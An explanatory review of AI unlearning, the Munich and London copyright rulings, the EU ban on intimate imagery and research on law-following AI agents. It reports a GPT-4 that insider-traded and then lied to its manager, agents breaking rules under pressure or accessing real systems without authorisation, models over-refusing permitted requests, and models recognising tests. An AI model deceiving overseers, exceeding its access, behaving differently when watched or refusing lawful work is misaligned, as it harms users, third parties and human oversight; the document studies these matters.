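In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. To check whether further training simply teaches the information afresh, Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so the facts must have remained in the parameters. However, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a fair case that many tests lack this control and that results vary widely between tasks.

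A more promising approach is to apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a fresh network to imitate the resulting model without inheriting its parameters. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some tests, the fresh network resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on filtered data. But the method took 60–80% of the computation of full retraining, which is far too much for one person's request.

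Most of these experiments concern facts, books or dangerous knowledge that many documents mention. A single customer's record may be easier to remove, or may never have been memorised. But a company cannot show that the address is gone from the model just by checking that its chatbot no longer gives it out.

### GEMA v OpenAI

Copyright law can also limit what a model may store or produce, because copying a protected work generally requires permission. GEMA, which manages the rights of composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I decided largely in GEMA's favour.

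Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word when simply asked for them by song title. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns rather than texts, that users' prompts produce the output, and that a European exception for text and data mining covers training.

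The court's reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The matching texts were too long and complex to be a coincidence, so the lyrics must be present in the model.
2. GEMA did not have to show which parameters hold them. It was enough that the model can generate recognisable lyrics.
3. A copy may take any form, including probability values, so the memorised lyrics are a reproduction in the legal sense.
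4. The exception for text and data mining allows copying for temporary analysis. It doesn't cover copies that stay in the model, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains.
5. OpenAI is responsible for the outputs, because it designed and trained the models.

OpenAI must stop reproducing the nine lyrics "both in the model and in outputs", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), which puts the possible fine at up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the reproductions and pay damages. A filter that blocks the lyrics would keep them out of the outputs but leave the copy in the parameters. The court acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a finished model but still left the problem to the provider, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Unlike the other requirements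 in this class, this one can also be met by buying a licence from GEMA, which would make the same model lawful without changes.

The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and a case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, still listed the appeal as pending in September 2026. OpenAI says the decision rests on a misunderstanding, because its models keep no copies that anyone could simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026)). The Munich court saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice, but it noted that a Hungarian case already pending there, C-250/25, raised the same questions of interpretation.

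On 31 July 2026 the same regional court ruled against Suno, a company whose models generate music, and ordered it to pay damages (Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*). The case concerned six songs. The court again held that memorisation in the model is a reproduction, and compared it to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an approximate version of the original in mathematical form. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court separately found that offering the model to the public infringed copyright. Under that second finding, a company probably couldn't avoid liability just by moving its computers out of Germany.

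### The London ruling

A week before the OpenAI decision, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability AI had unlawfully imported it into the United Kingdom. The judge accepted that an intangible object, such as a file of parameters, could be an infringing copy. But it would have to contain a copy, and she found that the parameters held only patterns learned from the pictures.

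The London and Munich rulings differ in their legal reasoning, but the courts also had different evidence before them. The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between the rulings, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* also describes them as sharply different. In London, Getty did not claim that the parameters stored its photographs, and the court had nothing comparable to GEMA's demonstration in Munich that a one-line question could get its lyrics out of ChatGPT.

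The London view also describes most of a model's training data better. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The 70-billion-parameter version takes up about 140 gigabytes, around 0.2% of the size of that text, so it can't contain more than a small part of it. The Munich view fits the exceptions, such as a famous song or a Harry Potter novel. A sensible rule would treat the model as containing a copy of only those works that somebody can get out of it in recognisable form. That rule doesn't settle how much effort getting them out may take. The Munich court could avoid the question because the prompts were so simple, but a court would have to answer it if a passage appeared only once in 10,000 attempts.

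Refusals make it harder to judge from outside how much a model has memorised. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce about 77% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. The lower figure may mean that GPT-4.1 had memorised less of the book, or only that it refused earlier.

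### The EU ban on intimate imagery and abuse material

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban followed an international outcry over the chatbot Grok, which had briefly produced sexualised images of real people on the platform X.

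The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) prohibits companies from putting a system on the market if it is intended for such material. It prohibits a general system only if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse. Users violate the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

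A general image generator can therefore be lawful even if its safeguards occasionally let a banned image through. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority who said the ban was "not a strict prohibition". According to the regulation's introductory notes, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The notes don't specify an acceptable violation rate. Because the state of the art advances, safeguards that are adequate in 2026 may be inadequate two years later, even if the model and the law stay the same.

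Developers can choose measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking its outputs, restricting its use and acting on reports. According to the notes, what is reasonable also depends on how the company distributes the system, for instance as open source. If a system is meant for lawful intimate imagery, its provider needs a reliable way to obtain and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

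Consent is hard to turn into a constraint because a program can't detect it from a picture. Two identical pictures can differ in legality because one person agreed and the other didn't. A developer can require a verified record of consent or refuse all realistic intimate images of identifiable people. The second option is simpler but blocks some lawful images, a limitation most providers of general systems will probably accept.

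The safeguards are also unusually difficult to test, because generating abuse material can be a crime even when it is done as a test. The regulation allows such tests where national law provides a defence.

Violating the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). When the ban took effect, the European Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act. These sites exist for the banned purpose, so their survival reflects weak enforcement and has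 little to do with the quality of safeguards.

### Filtering, refusals and output checks

The three main technical safeguards guarantee different things:

| Measure | What it can guarantee | What it leaves possible | If somebody else runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model cannot memorise an item that every copy of the filtered data lacks | Missed items, and new combinations of lawful material | Still works |
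| Training the model to refuse | Nothing with certainty | A lower but unknown rate of violations, with the content still in the parameters | Further training may weaken it |
| Checking each output | Nothing that the check flags reaches the user | Whatever the check fails to recognise, and copies in the parameters | Works only if they keep the check |

Filtering is the only one of the three that keeps material out of the parameters. It has to happen before training, and modern datasets are so large that even a very good filter misses something. If a billion images include 10,000 illegal ones and the filter catches 99.9% of those, ten remain. Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reported over 1,000 confirmed cases of child abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of some five billion images that developers had used for training. Holding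 such images is illegal whatever the resulting model produces.

When filtering a model's training data works, the effect lasts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained on text filtered to remove material on dangerous biology withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. Che and colleagues needed 16 steps to undo unlearning. They used different models and tests, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does not replace a check on outputs.

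Training a model to refuse works like a soft constraint. It requires few extra resources and allows for context, since the same medical question may be harmless from one user and worrying from another. An output check is a hard constraint, but only on the content it detects. For the nine songs, a program can compare each answer with the lyrics and catch almost every close match. An image classifier has to judge new images, and it will block some that are permitted and allow some that are prohibited.

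Companies usually combine the measures. Suppose users make 100,000 attempts to obtain banned images, the model refuses 99% of them, and an output check catches 99% of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, about ten images get through. If both tend to fail on the same unusual requests, the number could be as high as 1,000. A company therefore needs to test the safeguards together, because it cannot work out from the separate failure rates how many images will reach users.

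## AI agents and the law at large

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software. The model issues commands, and an ordinary program carries them out, for example by opening a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. If an agent gets tax law wrong, it may already have filed an incorrect return, while a chatbot would only have given bad advice. A program can check a chatbot's answers against nine song lyrics because the lyrics are known in advance, but nobody can list in advance everything to check for in an agent's actions.

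It is harder to know which laws an AI agent needs to follow than to know that a car needs traffic law, even though traffic law is hard to formalise. Suppose the owner of a shop in Ohio asks an agent to win back former customers. Depending on how the agent does this, rules on advertising, discounts, email marketing and data protection may apply, and the owner has mentioned none of them. If some of the customers live in Germany, the same email may be lawful in one country and need prior consent in the other, and the customer list may not include where people live. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) lists several places whose law could apply: where the agent operates, or where its servers, its developer, its user or the people affected are. It is also unsettled who should choose among them.

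Many of the duties are standards, such as reasonable care or loyalty to a client, which are even vaguer than the terms that cause trouble in traffic law. They also depend on the agent's role. An agent that negotiates for a shopper owes her quite different duties than an agent working for the store would.

### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should require developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally, at least where the stakes are high. Their argument has roughly six premises:

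1. Companies are trying to build agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and people commit many crimes and civil wrongs at computers.
2. An agent that serves its user loyally does not automatically obey the law.
3. Punishing people afterwards is a weak safeguard in some settings, above all in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state.
4. Language models can increasingly read and apply laws as they are written, so nobody has to translate them into code first.
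5. The law can impose duties on something that has no rights.
6. Laws enacted by a democracy are a more legitimate standard for an agent than values chosen by a company.

The second premise doesn't require a malicious agent. A drug smuggler may keep to the speed limit because a traffic stop would endanger the cargo, and a loyal agent could obey most laws for a similar reason. It would break them when its user stood to gain and detection was unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen" and expect some customers to want them. The market may not correct this. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that, contrary to an old prediction, society has not rejected autonomous agents that lack credible means of making them safe.

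For the third premise, they imagine a president who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. A human soldier would have a duty to refuse, and some would. If the agents obey and courts later hold that the president is immune, neither conscience nor the threat of punishment will have prevented the killing.

Engineers write traffic rules and line ratings as constraints. Under the fourth premise, the agent instead reads the statute, and training is supposed to give the agent a strong tendency to comply. This approach covers far more law than anyone could formalise, but by itself it is only a soft constraint.

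O'Keefe and colleagues ask for less than perfect obedience to every law. They consider core parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law much more important than niche rules, and might let an agent take some legal risks. They are unsure when requiring agents to follow the law is justified outside government. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

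### Legal alignment

Kolt and colleagues place this proposal in a wider programme they call legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. One part of it is obeying the content of the law. For example, an agent that writes advertisements would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not the law on fraud formally applies to agents.

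Another part of this research applies lawyers' methods of interpretation to the written principles that developers already give their models. A principle such as "uphold fairness" gives little guidance in a particular case. Courts have long used precedents and conventions for reading statutes to interpret vague texts, and these methods could make a model's reading of its principles more predictable.

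The programme also borrows legal structures. The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as employees. It sometimes requires them to ask for clarification, and it limits what they may delegate. Both rules would suit an AI agent that receives an ambiguous order or delegates part of a task to another agent.

Kolt and colleagues regard law as a minimum standard for good behaviour. One advantage they see in this standard is that legislatures and courts update it "automatically". A trained model does not update with the law, however, and may still follow a repealed statute. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers will have to keep updating both the legal sources that agents use and the tests of compliance.

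### Knowing, recognising and acting

An agent needs three separate abilities to comply with the law. It must answer questions about the law correctly, recognise when the law applies to what it is doing, and follow the law even when this interferes with its task.

Suppose a conference organiser tells an agent to send a caterer the list of participants and their meals by noon. If asked directly, the agent may correctly explain that European law gives special protection to data on health and religion. But during the task, it has to notice that "coeliac" and "halal" next to people's names may reveal such data. It then has to remove the names or ask the organiser, even as the deadline approaches.

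Legal exams mostly test knowledge, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent looks up the law when nobody has mentioned it. In LegalBench, a set of legal tasks from 2023 that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82% of the time, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. Newer models are probably better at both, and recall matters less for an agent that can look up a statute.

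In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company that was under pressure to perform. The model received an inside tip about a merger and was told that management disapproved of insider trading. It usually traded on the tip anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Ignorance of the rule cannot explain this behavior, but an experiment with one simulated company and a 2023 model is weak evidence about agents today.

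### Choosing a picture

The best recent experiment, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), tests whether agents comply with copyright law in ordinary office work. Agents had to choose a picture for a commercial website, merchandise such as T-shirts, or an investor presentation. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain, and half came from a commercial photo library with no sign of a licence. The pictures were matched in pairs so that they looked equally good, and agents could tell them apart only by reading the copyright notice in a file's metadata. A lawful picture was always available.

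Each request had four versions. One did not mention copyright, one told the agent to respect it, one stressed that the user was in a hurry, and one stressed the hurry and added that licences were nothing to worry about. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent chose a restricted picture, averaged over the three tasks, for four of the 11 models and for human participants.

| | No mention | Respect copyright | Hurry | Don't worry about licences |
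|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Humans | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |

An agent that ignored copyright and picked a picture at random would choose a restricted one half the time. Without a reminder, Llama 4 Scout did no better than this, and the best models did only somewhat better. People without legal training did about as badly.

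The last column is the most informative. Telling people not to worry about licences made them choose restricted pictures more often, as one would expect, but it made all seven proprietary models choose them less often. Hui and colleagues suggest that mentioning licences may have worked as a reminder. If so, these models mainly failed to recognise that licences were relevant, because they complied more often when licences were mentioned, even in an instruction not to worry about them. The four models with openly available parameters behaved more like the human participants.

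An analysis of 100 violations by three of the models supports the same conclusion. In about 45% of them, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25%, it opened the metadata but then assumed that the user already had the rights to a picture in the project folder, or lost track of which pictures it had ruled out. The agent acknowledged the problem and put the user's wishes first in only about 10%. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and its categories involve judgement.

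The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks in the table. The 176 participants were spread over 12 combinations of task and request, about 15 for each. Apparently one person out of about 45 chose a restricted picture after being told to respect copyright. The true human rate could still be around 10%, close to that of the best models. The weaker models' rates, at 20–25%, are too far above the human rate for chance to explain the difference.

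### European law and a boss in a hurry

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more areas of law, including data protection, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. It uses 600 requests, produced by rewording 60 harmless ones that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. A program compares the agent's commands with a list of unlawful settings based on EU legislation. Across seven models, the share of runs without an unlawful command ranged from 38% for Qwen3 14B to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models were not consistently better, since the smallest of three Qwen models did better than the other two.

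These percentages are hard to interpret without human or random-choice results for comparison. The rewording also made some requests less clear. In the worst category, agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of runs, and the researchers had to discard the rest. The study is better evidence that agents often overlook legal duties than of how often they do so in real offices.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, tested how social pressure affects agents' compliance with rules. They extracted 847 rules from data-protection laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards, and had language models build 4,128 scenarios around them. Every agent received a charter telling it to comply. Without pressure, GPT-5 scored 99% for compliance, with serious violations weighted more heavily. When a supposed senior executive demanded the result, its score fell to 40% and Claude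 3.5's fell from 99% to 79%. On average across six models, pressure from authority lowered compliance by 49 points and urgency lowered it by 35.

In *Copyright-Bench*, by contrast, time pressure changed the violation rate by only a few points. One reason may be that its users added only a short remark, while the harshest scenarios in the other study contain several paragraphs of orders, deadlines and personal appeals. Another may be that the violation rate for pictures was already close to chance. Language models wrote the pressure scenarios and may have judged some of the results, which makes the exact figures doubtful. Some of the rules are also not laws. An executive cannot waive a customer's right to data protection but may well be allowed to waive a company's own security procedure, so obeying her is not always a breach.

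All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. Only *Copyright-Bench* gives any indication of how compliance is changing over time. The average violation rate of OpenAI's models over the four kinds of request fell from 36% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 31% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Compliance improved only slightly while the models became far more capable.

In 2026, laboratories' agents also entered real systems without authorisation. The cases involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, among others. They show that outsiders can be affected, but it is up to the authorities to decide whether anybody broke the law.

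### Instructions, training and outside checks

A developer can write a rule into the agent's instructions, train the agent to follow it, or have a separate program check each action before it takes effect.

In *Copyright-Bench*, a reminder cut violations by half or more in every model. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant European laws and told it to comply, but its results barely changed. Perhaps a copyright notice is easier to act on than an article of a regulation, which the agent must first apply to the case. The charter in the pressure tests seemed to work almost perfectly until somebody pressured the agent.

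The effect of training is harder to isolate, because companies don't publish enough about it. The proprietary models' resistance when told "don't worry about licences" may come from safety training, as Hui and colleagues suggest, or from the reminder effect. These models still chose a restricted picture in 20–38% of those runs.

None of the three studies tested an outside check, but its effect in *Copyright-Bench* is easy to work out. A short program could read the notice in the chosen file and reject the picture if a photo library owned it. The violation rate would fall to zero, because every restricted picture carried such a notice. The researchers also tried a version without the notices, in which many models did considerably worse. In that version, the program could only reject every picture or accept every picture. Like a safety filter on a machine, an outside check depends on the information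 it receives, and few legal duties come with such a notice.

A second language model could check duties that a simple program cannot. In one set-up in the pressure tests, several agents debated before acting. With GPT-4o, compliance was 70% in this set-up, against 39% for a hierarchy of agents that divided up the work. But a single agent that reasoned before each step reached 72%, so the higher compliance probably did not come from the extra agents.

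### Bad laws, timid agents and disputed meanings

Some laws are unjust, and an agent that followed every law of a dictatorship could help enforce censorship. O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring agents to follow only core laws, which removes part of this problem. Kolt and colleagues base their case on the legitimacy of democratic lawmaking, so it is much weaker where laws are not made democratically. An agent can also often obey an unjust law without helping to enforce it. But someone has to decide which laws count, and if AI companies do, the law loses much of its advantage over values the companies write themselves.

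Another objection, from the online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, is that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true, but much law settles questions on which people's preferences differ, such as how long copyright should last. Law also protects third parties from what the user prefers.

An agent may also become so cautious that it refuses lawful work. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4.5, which refused 85–99% of forbidden requests but also 15–29% of permitted ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests are unlawful, an agent that refuses 95% of those and 15% of the lawful ones would block 95 unlawful tasks and 1,485 lawful ones. Real agents are unlikely to refuse so many lawful requests, because developers tend to test refusals on requests that look suspicious. In *Copyright-Bench*, agents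 completed over 98% of their tasks, so the reminder evidently didn't make them give up. But every task in that test had a lawful alternative, which a journalist who needs one particular document may not have.

Even experts disagree about what the law means, as the courts in Munich and London did about copies inside a model. Kolt and colleagues treat the method of interpretation as a choice for the designer. For example, a literal reading of a rule against giving customer data to "third parties" forbids a company's agent to use an outside storage service, while a reading based on the rule's purpose may allow a service that only stores the files. Human lawyers face the same uncertainty and usually deal with it by asking, or by choosing an action that is lawful on either reading. An agent can do both, but it would be much less useful if it consulted a lawyer at every step. The remaining difference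 is scale, as with self-driving cars, because a widely used agent can repeat the same doubtful reading for millions of people.

### Who should bear the duty?

Existing law places duties on people and organisations, so one option is simply to hold whoever runs an AI agent liable for what it does. O'Keefe and colleagues don't oppose such liability, but they want the agent to have duties of its own, just as a human employee must obey the law even when the employer orders otherwise. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes this approach as orthodox agency law extended to artificial agents.

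The analogy is imperfect because an employee can lose her savings or her freedom, while an agent has neither. Many offences also require intent or knowledge, and it is disputed whether a program can have either. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court could ask what intent or knowledge it would infer if a human had done the same things. Legislators in California and New York have begun to write laws in this way, describing certain risks from advanced models as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

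Even if the law placed duties on AI agents, people would in practice bear most of the burden, because only they can design, test or withdraw an agent. A duty on the agent is mainly useful where the operator's duty does not cover what the agent did. If an agent trades on a tip that its owner never saw, the owner can claim to have known nothing. A rule that the agent must not trade on such tips gives regulators a specific requirement to impose on its developer.

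O'Keefe and colleagues want proof that an AI agent complies with the law before the government deploys it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that the agent should obey the law even when instructed not to. Such proof would be hard to provide because, by the 3/n rule, even a long test without a failure cannot rule out rare failures. Kolt and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested, so an agent that refuses every unlawful order in a test may not refuse a real one.
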